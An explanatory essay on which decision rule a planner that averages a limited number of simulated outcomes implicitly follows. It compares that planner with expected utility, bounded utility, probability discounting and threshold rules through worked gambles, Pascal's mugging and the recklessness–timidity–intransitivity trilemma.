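# Which Decision Rule a Finite-Sample Planner Implicitly Follows

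## What does a planner do when it decides from a limited number of samples?

A finite-sample planner is an agent that simulates a limited number of possible outcomes for each option, averages how good they are, and takes the option with the highest average. Computer scientists build planning software this way, and some psychologists think that people decide in a similar way. With only a hundred simulations, an event with a probability of one in a million will almost never turn up, so the planner will nearly always choose as if the event could not happen.

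Whether that matters depends on what the planner is trying to approximate, which is usually the expected utility of each option.

### Expected utility

A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent, or how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act A is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the agent does A:

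EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Under expected utility theory, the dominant account of rational choice, the agent should pick the act for which this sum is highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella the walker stays dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 in any weather. Without it the walk is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The entry then changes the utilities to 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The outcomes are still ranked in the same order, but the walker should now leave the umbrella, because that has an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it. The choice therefore depends on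 the sizes of the utilities as well as their order, and when some outcomes are rare and enormous, it depends mostly on the sizes.

Utility is also different from money. A second million may be worth much less to someone than the first, and a utility figure already reflects that. The diminishing value of money is therefore not a reason to turn down a utility of 1,000,000 in an example below.

A utility function is bounded if its values have both a ceiling and a floor, and unbounded otherwise. The mathematician Gabriel Cramér proposed a ceiling in 1728, when he wrote that a sensible man gets no more use from an enormous sum than from 10 or 20 million coins. With a ceiling of M, a prize of probability p can add at most p × M to an option's expected utility, so a sufficiently improbable prize adds little. Without a ceiling, a large enough prize can make up for any probability above zero, however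 small.

A utility scale can be unbounded without containing an infinite value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the rivals to expected utility theory, treats unbounded and infinite utilities as different problems. Pascal's wager, the argument that one should bet on God because eternal life is infinitely good, depends on an infinite prize. If instead 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, 4,000 are twice as good as 2,000, and so on without limit, every prize is finite but there is no largest one.

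The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that a rational agent's utility should be bounded, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces this requirement to an axiom called continuity. Suppose an agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B. Continuity requires that some lottery between A and C be exactly as good as B. A prize of infinite utility violates the axiom, since any chance of winning it would be better than B. This argument rules out infinite prizes. Ruling out an endless scale of finite prizes requires also applying the axiom to gambles with infinitely many possible prizes, whose expected utility can be infinite although each prize is finite. A person can reasonably reject that step, so the argument doesn't rule out unbounded utility, which causes problems later on.

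### Why planners simulate

To compute an expected utility exactly, an agent has to consider every possible outcome. The walker has only a handful, but many real decisions have infinitely many, and the sum becomes an integral. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu note in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that this integral is generally intractable. Planning ahead adds to the difficulty because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. A plan of 20 steps, each with 10 possible results, has 10^20 possible histories.

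A planner can avoid listing every possible outcome by using a simulator, a procedure that takes a situation and an action and returns one possible next situation with the right probability. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) presents one such planner, Robust Sparse Sampling. The amount of computation it needs does not depend on the number of possible states, so it can work even when there are infinitely many. Ng and Jordan (2013) prove a similar result in *PEGASUS*. If the set of candidate plans is simple enough, the number of simulations their method needs for good estimates does not depend on the size of the state space. That number does grow with the largest possible reward relative to the tolerated error. Ng and Jordan assume that this reward is finite, so their guarantee does not cover an agent with unbounded utilities.

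Lieder and colleagues apply the same idea to the human mind. In their account, a person can mentally simulate only one outcome at a time. The time a decision takes is therefore proportional to the number of outcomes simulated, and a person in a hurry can simulate only a few.

### The procedure, and the chance of a hit

A planner with a sample budget of n simulates n outcomes of each option, drawing each outcome with the probability that the planner's beliefs assign to it. It averages the utilities of each option's outcomes and chooses the option with the highest average. Lieder and colleagues call this way of drawing outcomes representative sampling. They note that the resulting estimate is unbiased, meaning that the averages from many runs would centre on the true expected utility, but the planner decides after one run.

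A planner might face a choice between a certain utility of 1 and a gamble that gives a utility of 1,000,000 with probability 1 in 1,000 and otherwise nothing. The gamble has an expected utility of 1,000, which is 1,000 times that of the certain option, so a planner that maximises expected utility would choose the gamble.

A planner with n = 100 simulates 100 plays of the gamble and compares their average with that of the sure option, which is always 1. If no play wins, the gamble averages 0 and the planner takes the sure 1. If one play wins, the gamble averages 1,000,000 / 100 = 10,000 and the planner takes the gamble. The planner therefore gambles exactly when it samples at least one hit, which is a simulated outcome in which the rare event occurs.

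The chance of that is easy to derive. If the event has probability p, a single draw misses it with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one hit is what remains:

P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When np is small, this is very nearly np. Adding up the n separate chances of a hit gives np exactly, and the sum overstates the answer only because it counts runs with two or more hits more than once. The overstatement is roughly (np)²/2, which is negligible when np is 0.01 and serious when np is 1. For an event of probability 1 in 1,000 the formula gives:

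| Sample budget n | np | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 95.0% |

The planner with 100 samples sees the prize in about 9.5% of runs and takes the gamble. In the other 90.5% it takes the sure 1, which is therefore its typical choice, the one it makes in more than half of repeated runs. Its expected utility is about 96, compared with 1,000 if it always took the gamble.

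The planner's simulator produces the prize with the correct probability, and its estimate of the lottery's value is unbiased. But with 100 draws the estimate can only be 0, 10,000, 20,000 and so on, never the correct value of 1,000. Raising the prize from a million to a trillion would not help, because the prize would still appear in 9.5% of runs and the planner would take the sure 1 in the rest.

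Rare disasters work the same way. Lieder and colleagues consider a game of Russian roulette that offers a small thrill, worth 1, with probability 5/6 and death, set at minus a billion, with probability 1/6. To decline at least 99.99% of the time, a planner needs 51 samples, which is a lot of thought for an easy question. They then lower the probability of disaster to one in a million, as might hold for riding a motorcycle without a helmet, and keep the loss at a billion. The risk costs about 1,000 in expected utility, while every other outcome is worth at most 1 either way. A planner would need almost 700,000 samples for an even chance of noticing the disaster at all. (The paper prints the formula for a hit as if it were the chance of a miss, a slip that leaves this figure unaffected, since at an even chance the two are equal.)

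### Fresh draws or shared states

A planner can produce its samples in two ways, which correspond to two descriptions of a gamble in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A lottery is a list of consequences with their probabilities. An act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world, such as an egg being rotten or fresh. If the planner represents its options as lotteries, it samples each one independently. If it represents them as acts, it can draw n states of the world once and score every option in each.

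Whether the options share sampled states or get fresh draws doesn't matter in the running example, because the sure option pays 1 in every state. It matters when several options depend on the same rare event. Suppose the planner compares the gamble above with an improved version that pays 1 more in every state. With shared states, the improved version's average is higher by exactly 1 in every run, so the planner always picks it. With fresh draws, the planner picks the plain gamble whenever its 100 draws contain more hits than the improved version's 100, which happens in about 8.7% of runs.

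PEGASUS is a shared-state method. A simulator ordinarily generates its own random numbers, but Ng and Jordan require one that takes them as input. They draw a fixed set of scenarios, each with a starting state and a string of random numbers, and run every candidate plan through the same set. A plan's result in a given scenario is therefore fully determined, and the estimate for each plan is still an average over simulated histories.

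DESPOT, a planner for agents that only partly observe their surroundings, also works from a small set of scenarios. *HyP-DESPOT* (2018) describes the planner as building a tree of possible futures that branches on every action, but only on observations that occur in the sampled scenarios. The search therefore never works out a response to an observation that no scenario contains. *DESPOT* (2016) reports that the planner may also overfit when there are many possible observations, choosing a plan that suits the sampled scenarios rather than the world, and that penalizing complicated plans reduces this problem.

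Evaluating every option on the same sampled states makes the comparison between them fairer, but it doesn't change the chance that the sample includes the rare state. If the sample misses that state, the planner evaluates every option without it.

### Pascal's mugging

Missing the prize looks like a mistake in the running example, but it looks sensible in one well-known case.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, named this problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out. The threat is almost certainly empty. But a short description can specify a number so large that, if each life counts equally, multiplying it by the threat's tiny probability still gives an expected loss that outweighs everything else in the calculation.

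*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns this into a dialogue with numbers. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a magical reward the next day. Pascal's utility function is unbounded and counts happy days of life. He puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^16). The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) of them. The expected gain is 100 days, minus the one Pascal gives up. Pascal finds no flaw in the math and hands over his wallet.

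Most people think that he should have kept it. Yudkowsky wonders in his post whether he ignores sufficiently small probabilities entirely, and some philosophers have defended explicit rules for doing so. According to the wiki of LessWrong, the site that hosts the post, it is hard to state a formal rule for refusing to pay that does not also give stupid results elsewhere, such as still refusing after the mugger has given compelling evidence of his powers.

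A finite-sample planner would keep the wallet without any such rule. With 100 samples, its chance of simulating even one future in which the mugger delivers is about 1 in 100 trillion. But the same planner usually passes up a 1-in-1,000 chance of a million and rides without a helmet. Its refusals also depend on how long it computes. In the running example, if it drew 10,000 samples instead of 100, with the same beliefs and values, it would sample the prize at least once in all but about 1 in 20,000 runs and take the gamble.

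It is therefore unclear what attitude this planner has to small probabilities. Its choices might match those of a known rule that an agent could adopt on purpose, or they might follow a pattern of their own. It is also unclear whether the planner's blindness to them protects it from muggers or is a defect that happens to give the right answer when it meets one.

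## What explicit rules tell an agent to ignore small probabilities?

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli was the first to propose ignoring small probabilities. Early in the eighteenth century he devised a gamble that Gabriel Cramer later simplified into the coin game now called the St. Petersburg game. A player flips a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every flip. The expected payout is infinite, but few people would pay much to play. Bernoulli suggested that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls" (quoted in Kosonen 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*). Philosophers now call any such rule probability discounting, or Nicolausian discounting.

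The two best-known modern defenders of ignoring small probabilities disagree about whether an agent must do so. Nicholas Smith, in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), holds that a rational agent may round small probabilities down to zero but doesn't have to, and that the cut-off can vary between situations. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, thinks an agent should round them down, whatever utilities are at stake. He argues that in the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging, people who maximise expected utility will very probably end up poor and near death for no good reason. An expected-utility maximiser can answer that the size of the prize is a good reason, so Monton's argument is more an appeal to intuition than a proof, though many people share the intuition.

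There is also no agreed cut-off. The naturalist Buffon put it at 1 in 10,000, his figure for the chance that a man of 56 dies within a day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet got 1 in 144,768 from the difference between the daily risks of death at ages 47 and 37. Monton's figure is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails fifty times in a row, and he thinks that each person may choose their own. Under all three cut-offs, an agent would ignore the 1-in-10-quadrillion chance that Bostrom's mugger delivers, but not a 1-in-1,000 chance of a million.

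### Dropping improbable outcomes

Kosonen calls the simplest version naive discounting. The agent fixes a threshold t and, for each option, drops every outcome with a probability below t. It then divides each remaining probability by their total so that they add up to 1 again. Finally, it picks the option with the highest expected utility under the new probabilities.

A naive discounter is indifferent between nothing and a free ticket that pays a million with a probability below t. This violates statewise dominance, under which an option that is never worse than another and sometimes better must be preferable. An obvious repair is to break ties by undiscounted expected utility, a rule Kosonen calls lexical discounting. She uses the two options below to show that this rule fails too. The threshold is 0.03 for ease of calculation, much higher than anyone would choose.

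| Probability of the state | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Option Y | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Y is better than X in one state and equal to it in the others, but the agent prefers X. X has a 0.01 chance of 100, which the agent drops, and a 0.5 chance of 10, so its score is 10 × 0.5/0.99, or about 5.05. Y has a 0.02 chance of 100, which the agent also drops, and a 0.49 chance of 10, so its score is 10 × 0.49/0.98, or exactly 5. In the state where Y is better, the prize is 100 instead of 10, so the agent ignores it when scoring Y, and the rescaling shifts part of that state's probability to the outcome of getting nothing.

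The agent's choice also depends on how finely it divides up the possible outcomes, because splitting an outcome can push the probability of each part below the threshold.

### Dropping improbable states

A state discounter instead deletes every state of the world with a probability below t, rescales the probabilities of the others, and compares the options by their expected utility in the remaining states. With X and Y, it deletes both 0.01 states for both options, so each option scores 5. The tie-breaker then favours Y, whose undiscounted expected utility is 6.9, against 6 for X.

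The agent still needs a way to decide what counts as one state. Kosonen suggests merging possibilities in which the options under comparison have the same payoffs. But if the agent compares options two at a time, this can make its preferences cyclic. In her example, a machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold is 0.02.

| Number drawn | 1 | 2 | 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
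| Option B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option C | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

When the agent compares A with B, the numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with probability 0.02, which is just high enough for the agent to count it. A scores 20 and beats B. When it compares B with C, the number 1 is a separate state with probability 0.01, which the agent ignores, so B wins by 10 to 1. When it compares C with A, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states and the agent ignores both, so C wins by 1 to 0. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

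The agent can avoid this by dividing up the states once for the whole menu, but then adding an option can change which states it ignores. It can instead compare each option separately with a fixed baseline, such as doing nothing. That removes the circle, but the agent again prefers X to Y.

### Dropping the tails

Tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas (2020) set out in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, does best on these tests. The agent ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best. An outcome is in the right tail if the probability of doing at least that well is t or less, and in the left tail if the probability of doing at least that badly is t or less. The agent then computes the option's expected utility given that the outcome is in neither tail, and uses the tails only to break ties. As before, the dropped probability is spread over the remaining outcomes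 in proportion to their probabilities.

Under this rule, whether an outcome counts depends on how extreme it is compared with the option's other outcomes. An outcome with a probability of one in a billion still counts if it lies in the middle of the distribution, whereas naive discounting would ignore it.

Kosonen's formal version also splits an outcome that straddles the threshold, so the agent removes a probability of exactly t from each end. For X, the 0.03 removed from the top consists of the 0.01 chance of 100 and 0.02 of the chance of 10. For Y, it consists of the 0.02 chance of 100 and 0.01 of the chance of 10. Both options keep a 0.48 chance of 10 out of a total remaining probability of 0.94, so both score about 5.1 and the tie-breaker correctly picks Y.

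Another rule in her thesis, stochastic discounting, shrinks extreme outcomes. The agent keeps the probability of an extreme gain but reduces its value to the largest gain that the agent has a non-negligible chance of equalling or exceeding. It treats extreme losses the same way. In X, the 0.01 chance of 100 becomes a 0.01 chance of 10. The probabilities don't change, so they don't need to be rescaled.

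Tail discounting has its own problems. An agent that uses it can accept a series of trades that is certain to lose money, and its choices can depend on events it cannot influence. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) describes a donor who can either save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a 1-in-10^18 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. A tail discounter saves the 1,000. But suppose there is already a 1% chance that 10^27 happy lives will exist whatever the donor does. With any threshold below 1%, an outcome that good is no longer in the tail, so the tail discounter funds the research. Barrett prefers a variant that considers only the difference an option makes to what would have happened anyway, which has the donor save the 1,000 in both cases.

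### Thresholds for harm and for abnormality

Risk managers use a rougher rule. When they assess a policy, such as licensing a food additive, they fully analyze only the possible harms whose risk exceeds a fixed level, called a de minimis threshold, and ignore the rest. Some advocates of the practice want the same threshold in every context. Others derive the threshold from the risks that people already run in everyday life.

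Unlike naive discounting, this practice screens out only harms, so a rare benefit still counts in full. It also isn't a complete theory of choice, because it doesn't settle what to do with the probability of a dismissed harm. The worked example below therefore assumes that the agent rescales as a naive discounter would.

In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Martin Smith applies a threshold to abnormality instead of probability. A state is abnormal to the extent that, given the agent's evidence, it would need special explanation if it turned out to be true. The agent ranks states by abnormality in whole numbers from 0, drops those ranked above the threshold, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and uses them to compute expected utility. Smith breaks ties by ordinary expected utility, and he considers it equally rational to maximise ordinary expected utility from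 the start.

One of Smith's motivating cases is a shopper choosing between two shops. The road to one passes some diplomatic buildings, so there is a slightly higher chance of hitting a car with an envoy inside, keeping the envoy from urgent negotiations, and so causing a nuclear war. Because the war would be so terrible, the expected-utility calculation could favor the other shop even if it is further away and more expensive. Smith allows the shopper to ignore this chain of accidents because it would require a lot of explanation if it happened.

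Under this rule, an agent can't ignore an outcome just because it is improbable. In a fair lottery with a billion tickets, some ticket has to win, and a win for one ticket needs no more explanation than a win for any other. No ticket's win is therefore abnormal, so the agent has to consider them all.

### Capping the utilities instead

The rules so far change which possibilities count without changing the utilities. An agent with a bounded utility function instead caps the utilities and keeps every probability, however small.

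The two approaches have similar effects when the chance of a vast prize is tiny, but they can differ when the prize is likely. Barrett changes his example to give the research a 0.9 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. A tail discounter now funds it, as nearly everyone would. An agent with bounded utility might still prefer to save the 1,000, because if the world is already near the utility ceiling, 10^27 more lives add almost nothing. Such an agent might even prefer a 1-in-10^18 chance of adding one life to an almost empty world over a near-certainty of adding 10^60 lives to a crowded one.

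These objections are strongest when the ceiling is low. A bounded agent can avoid them by setting its ceiling astronomically high, but then a mugger can tempt it with astronomically large prizes.

### One gamble under every rule

Suppose an agent can have a sure utility of 1 or play a lottery machine. If it plays, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing the winning ticket and gaining 1,000,000. There is also a 1 in 2,000 chance that the machine malfunctions and the agent loses 600,000. Otherwise the agent gets nothing. The expected utility of playing is 1,000 − 300 = 700.

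Suppose the probability threshold is 1 in 100, so the probabilities of the gain and the loss are both below it. For the normic rule, suppose a malfunction is abnormal enough to ignore but a winning ticket is not. For the bounded agent, suppose the figures are amounts of something valuable, such as happy days, and utility equals the amount up to 1,000 in either direction, then stays constant.

| Rule | What the agent ignores | Score of the gamble | Choice |
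|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Nothing | 700 | Gamble |
| Naive discounting | The gain and the loss | 0 | Sure 1 |
| State discounting | The winning and malfunction states | 0 | Sure 1 |
| Tail discounting | The gain and the loss | 0 | Sure 1 |
| De minimis threshold for harms | The loss | About 1,000 | Gamble |
| Normic threshold | The malfunction | About 1,000 | Gamble |
| Bounded utility | Nothing, but caps both at 1,000 | 0.5 | Sure 1 |

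The agents who screen out only the loss value the gamble more highly than an expected-utility maximiser does. Probability discounters can do the same if their threshold is unlucky. With a threshold of 1 in 1,500, a naive discounter ignores the loss but not the gain, and so also scores the gamble at about 1,000. Kosonen's version of tail discounting gives a lower score of about 334, because it removes a probability of 1 in 1,500 from the best outcomes, which leaves a third of the chance of winning.

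The bounded agent's choice depends on its cap, M. For any M up to 600,000, the gamble's score is M/1,000 − M/2,000 = M/2,000, so the agent plays if M is above 2,000.

### Timidity, recklessness or intransitivity

All of these rules have strange consequences, and Beckstead and Thomas show that this is unavoidable. Their argument starts with a person on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks good. But after 50,000 of them, the person holds a ticket that gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and dies soon afterward.

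Any theory for comparing such tickets must have at least one of three properties:

- **Recklessness:** for any sure payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, some larger finite payoff at that probability is better. Other authors call this fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** for any percentage, however small, there is some chance of some payoff that is so good that no finite increase in the payoff can make up for cutting its probability by that percentage.
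- **Intransitivity:** there are options A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

To see why, suppose a theory is not timid. Then there is some fixed percentage, say 0.1%, by which the probability of a payoff can always be cut if the payoff is made large enough to more than compensate. Doing this k times, starting from a sure payoff, gives a series of tickets, each better than the one before. The last pays out with probability 0.999^k, which falls below any chosen level if k is large enough and below one in a billion after 20,713 steps. If the theory is also transitive, this last ticket is better than the sure payoff, and raising its probability to exactly one in a billion can only improve it. The same reasoning works for any starting payoff and any target probability, so the theory is reckless.

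Beckstead and Thomas answer one argument for timidity, that a small cut in the chance of something enormous is a serious loss, with a case in which no single step takes much away. A mechanism has a 0.1 chance of being activated, and if it is, it saves 1,000 lives. An improved version saves 10,000 lives, but 1% of the time that it is activated, it fails and saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it fails. After 1,000 improvements, the mechanism saves 10^1003 lives with probability 0.099 and none if it fails. Someone who thinks the original mechanism is at least as good as the last one must reject one of these improvements, if their preferences are transitive. A tail discounter whose threshold lies between 0.099 and 0.1 would reject the first, because the 10,000 lives fall in the tail.

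An expected-utility maximiser with unbounded utility is reckless, and it accepts all the devil's swaps if its utility is proportional to the number of years. An agent with bounded utility is timid and stops swapping when the prize's utility is close to the maximum. If its utility is proportional to the number of years up to 10 billion and flat after that, it makes ten swaps and keeps a ticket that works with probability 0.99. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay on the problem, mentions this ticket as one the person could have kept.

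Naive discounters, tail discounters and state discounters who use a fixed baseline are also timid, but they stop much later. With a threshold of one in a million and utility proportional to years, they make 13,808 swaps and refuse the next one because it would take the probability below the threshold. By then they are almost as certain to die immediately as the reckless agent is. Beckstead and Thomas make the same complaint about a threshold of 0.00001, at which a tail discounter with unbounded utility would still give up any sure payoff for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one. Discounting limits how improbable a payoff the agent will pursue, but the thresholds that philosophers have proposed still allow very improbable ones.

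State discounters who compare options in pairs have intransitive preferences. Suppose that utility is again proportional to years, and that each of the devil's tickets works only in states where the previous one would have worked too. While the probabilities are above the threshold, the agent prefers the ticket with the bigger prize. Once they are below it, the agent ignores the states in which either ticket works, so the tickets tie at zero and the tie-breaker also favours the bigger prize. The agent therefore makes all 50,000 swaps, yet it prefers the original one-year ticket to the final one. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise discounting procedure, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts much like the reckless ones or to cyclic preferences. He thinks that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

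A de minimis threshold for harms makes an agent timid about losses, in a mirror-image sense, because just above the threshold the agent will accept any increase in the number of victims in exchange for a slight cut in the probability of the harm. The agent still maximises expected utility for gains, so it is reckless about them if its utility is unbounded.

Where the normic rule falls among the three depends on how the devil's tickets work. If a fair draw decides whether a ticket wins, every result is equally normal, so the agent can ignore none of them and is reckless if its utility is unbounded. If a ticket could win only through some extraordinary chain of events, the agent may ignore that possibility and keep the year it has. But Smith also permits ordinary expected-utility maximisation, so even then an agent whose utility is proportional to years may rationally accept all the devil's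 swaps.

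## Which of these rules does plain random sampling match?

A finite-sample planner doesn't apply any of these rules, so finding the one it resembles means comparing its choices with those each rule would make. The simplest useful test is a choice between a sure utility of c and a gamble that gives a prize worth V with a small probability p and nothing otherwise. If the prize comes up in k of the planner's n draws, the planner values the gamble at kV/n and takes it if this exceeds c.

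### Average and typical valuations

The expected number of hits is np, so the planner's average valuation is np × V/n = pV, which is exactly the gamble's expected utility. This holds for any budget, even a single draw. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000,000 and 100 samples, the runs divide up as follows:

| Hits | Valuation of the gamble | Share of runs | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
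| 0 | 0 | 90.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 9.1% | 905.7 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 0.45% | 89.8 |
| 3 or more | 30,000 or more | 0.015% | 4.5 |

The contributions add up to the correct 1,000, although in a typical run the planner thinks the gamble is worthless.

If 1,000 such planners considered the gamble, about 905 would value it at zero, so they would vote by a large majority to take the sure 1. If they averaged their valuations instead, the mean would usually be within 200 of the correct figure, and they would gamble.

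The planner's errors average out to zero, so one could describe it as an expected-utility maximiser with noise, but that description is misleading if it suggests that the planner overestimates as often as it underestimates. If it did, its typical choice would always be the option with the higher expected utility. In the example, the planner usually undervalues the gamble by 1,000 and occasionally overvalues it by 9,000 or more, so it gambles in only 9.5% of runs. If its valuations followed a bell curve with the same mean of 1,000 and standard deviation of about 3,160, it would gamble in about 62% of runs.

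### When a bigger prize stops mattering

If V is greater than nc, a single hit gives an average above c and settles the choice, so raising V further changes nothing.

Below nc, a larger prize makes the planner gamble more often only if it reduces the number of hits the planner needs. For example, suppose a planner with 100 samples chooses between a sure utility of 1 and a 0.02 chance of a prize. With a prize of 40, it needs three hits and gambles in 32% of runs. With a prize of 60, it needs two hits and gambles in 60%. With a prize of 120, it needs one hit and gambles in 87%, and raising the prize further, even to 120 trillion, does not change that percentage.

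This resembles a bounded utility function with a ceiling at nc, except that the ceiling rises with the utility of the sure option. An agent with a fixed utility ceiling of 10,000 can get at most 200 in expected utility from a 0.02 chance of a prize, so it might gamble against a sure 1 but never against a sure 1,000. The planner gambles in 87% of runs in both cases, as long as the prize is more than 100 times the sure utility.

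In this respect, the planner is more like a discounter. A discounter with unbounded utility will give up any sure payoff for a large enough prize, but only if the prize's probability is above the threshold.

### Where the threshold lies

When V is above nc, the planner's typical choice is the sure option if the sample contains no hit in more than half of runs. That means (1 − p)^n > 1/2, which rearranges to

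p < 1 − 2^(−1/n)

For a large sample budget n, the right-hand side is about ln 2 / n, or 0.69/n. The planner therefore typically ignores a rare prize whose probability is below this value. The same calculation applies to a rare disaster bad enough that sampling it once determines the choice.

The formula also gives the number of samples that corresponds to a given probability threshold. A threshold of one in a million corresponds to about 693,000 samples, which is the "almost 700,000" that Lieder and colleagues report for the motorcyclist. Buffon's threshold corresponds to about 6,900 samples, Condorcet's to about 100,000 and Monton's to about 1.4 quadrillion.

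But a discounter's choice changes completely at the threshold, while the planner's changes gradually. The table shows how probable an event must be for the planner to sample it in 10%, 50% and 90% of runs.

| Sample budget n | Hit in 10% of runs | Hit in 50% of runs | Hit in 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 95 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 5 |
| 100 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 145 | 1 in 44 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 9,490 | 1 in 1,443 | 1 in 435 |
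| 1,000,000 | 1 in 9.5 million | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 434,000 |

For all but the smallest budgets, the 90% figure is about 22 times the 10% figure. A larger budget moves the range between them towards smaller probabilities but doesn't narrow it in relative terms, so the planner's choice always depends largely on luck over a wide range of probabilities.

To describe this blur exactly, suppose the planner simulates each play by picking a random number between 0 and 1 and awarding the prize if the number is below p. It then sees at least one win in n plays exactly when the lowest of its n numbers is below p. In a choice between a sure option and a single large prize, the planner therefore behaves like a discounter who uses that lowest number as a threshold and picks a new one for every decision. With 100 samples, half of these thresholds are below 0.0069, and their mean is 1/101. Nicholas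 Smith allows a rational agent's threshold to vary between situations, but the planner's threshold varies even when it faces the same problem twice.

### What one hit does

In a run with one hit, the planner gives the event a weight of 1/n instead of p, so the weight is too high by a factor of 1/(np). With 100 samples, that factor is 10 for an event with probability 1 in 1,000 and 10,000 for an event with probability 1 in a million. Because the estimate is unbiased, the weight must average p over all runs. It is zero in most of them, so it must be too high in the rest.

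As a result, the planner sometimes accepts gambles that both expected-utility maximisers and discounters refuse. Suppose the prize in the running example is only 200. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.2, well below the sure 1, but a single hit raises the planner's estimate to 2, so it takes the gamble in 9.5% of runs. The planner can also be too cautious. Suppose it must choose between nothing and an option that yields 1 except for a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 200. The option has an expected utility of about 0.8, but if the loss appears once in the sample, the planner values the option at −1.01 and refuses it.

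These mistakes are usually exceptions, but in a narrow range the planner's typical choice is too bold. One example is a planner with 100 samples choosing between a 0.008 chance of 110 and a sure 1. The gamble's expected utility is only 0.88, but one hit makes it look worth 1.1, and the planner gets at least one hit in 55% of runs. This requires p to be between about 0.69/n and 1/n, and the prize to be between nc and c/p, where n is the number of samples, p is the chance of winning, and c is the sure payoff.

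### Where the rules agree and part

Of the explicit rules, tail discounting with a threshold of 0.69/n matches plain random sampling most closely, for two reasons. First, the chance of missing a group of outcomes depends on their total probability, not on each outcome's probability. Second, with that threshold, the planner misses the entire right tail of an option's distribution in half of its runs, and misses the entire left tail equally often.

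Second, when the planner misses an event, its draws come from the remaining outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. This has the same effect as a discounter's deliberate rescaling. Kosonen's stochastic discounting does not rescale.

Even so, the match is loose, because the planner misses both tails in only about a quarter of runs and samples from both in another quarter. The table below compares it with three explicit rules. The tail discounter and the naive discounter use a threshold of 0.69/n, which changes with the budget. The last column shows a naive discounter with a threshold fixed at 1 in 145. The budget is 100 except where stated, and the planner breaks ties by flipping a coin.

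| Choice | Finite-sample planner | Tail discounter | Naive discounter | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 1, or a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000,000 | Sure 1 (90% of runs) | Sure 1 | Sure 1 | Sure 1 |
| The same, with 10,000 samples | Gamble (over 99.9%) | Gamble | Gamble | Sure 1 |
| Nothing, or a gain of 1 with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 instead | Gamble (90%) | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
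| Sure 1, or a 0.005 chance of 1,000 and a 0.005 chance of 1,001 | Gamble (63%) | Gamble | Sure 1 | Sure 1 |
| Sure 1, or a 0.008 chance of 110 | Gamble (55%) | Sure 1 | Sure 1 | Sure 1 |
| A 1 in 150 chance of 1,000,000, or a 1 in 140 chance of 1 | The million (61%) | The 1 | The 1 | The 1 |

The fixed threshold stops matching the planner once the budget changes. A risk manager's de minimis threshold, which screens out only harms, would also fail to match it in the first row, because it would keep the million in the calculation. The naive discounter fails to match it when two similar prizes are each below the threshold but together above it.

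The last row counts against tail discounting too. Beckstead and Thomas object that a tail discounter never prefers a prize whose probability is just below the threshold to one whose probability is just above it, however much larger the first prize is. They call this threshold timidity. It implies that a chance of improving 10^80 lives is no better than a chance of improving one if the first chance is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold and the second is slightly above it.

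The planner doesn't have this problem when it compares two gambles. In the last row of the table, it samples the million in 49% of runs and then always picks it. It picks the smaller prize only if it samples that prize and misses the million, which happens in 26% of runs. In the remaining 25%, it samples neither and flips a coin. The threshold of 0.69/n therefore applies to choices between a gamble and a certain payoff. The planner can typically favour a less probable prize when the alternative is also unlikely to pay out.

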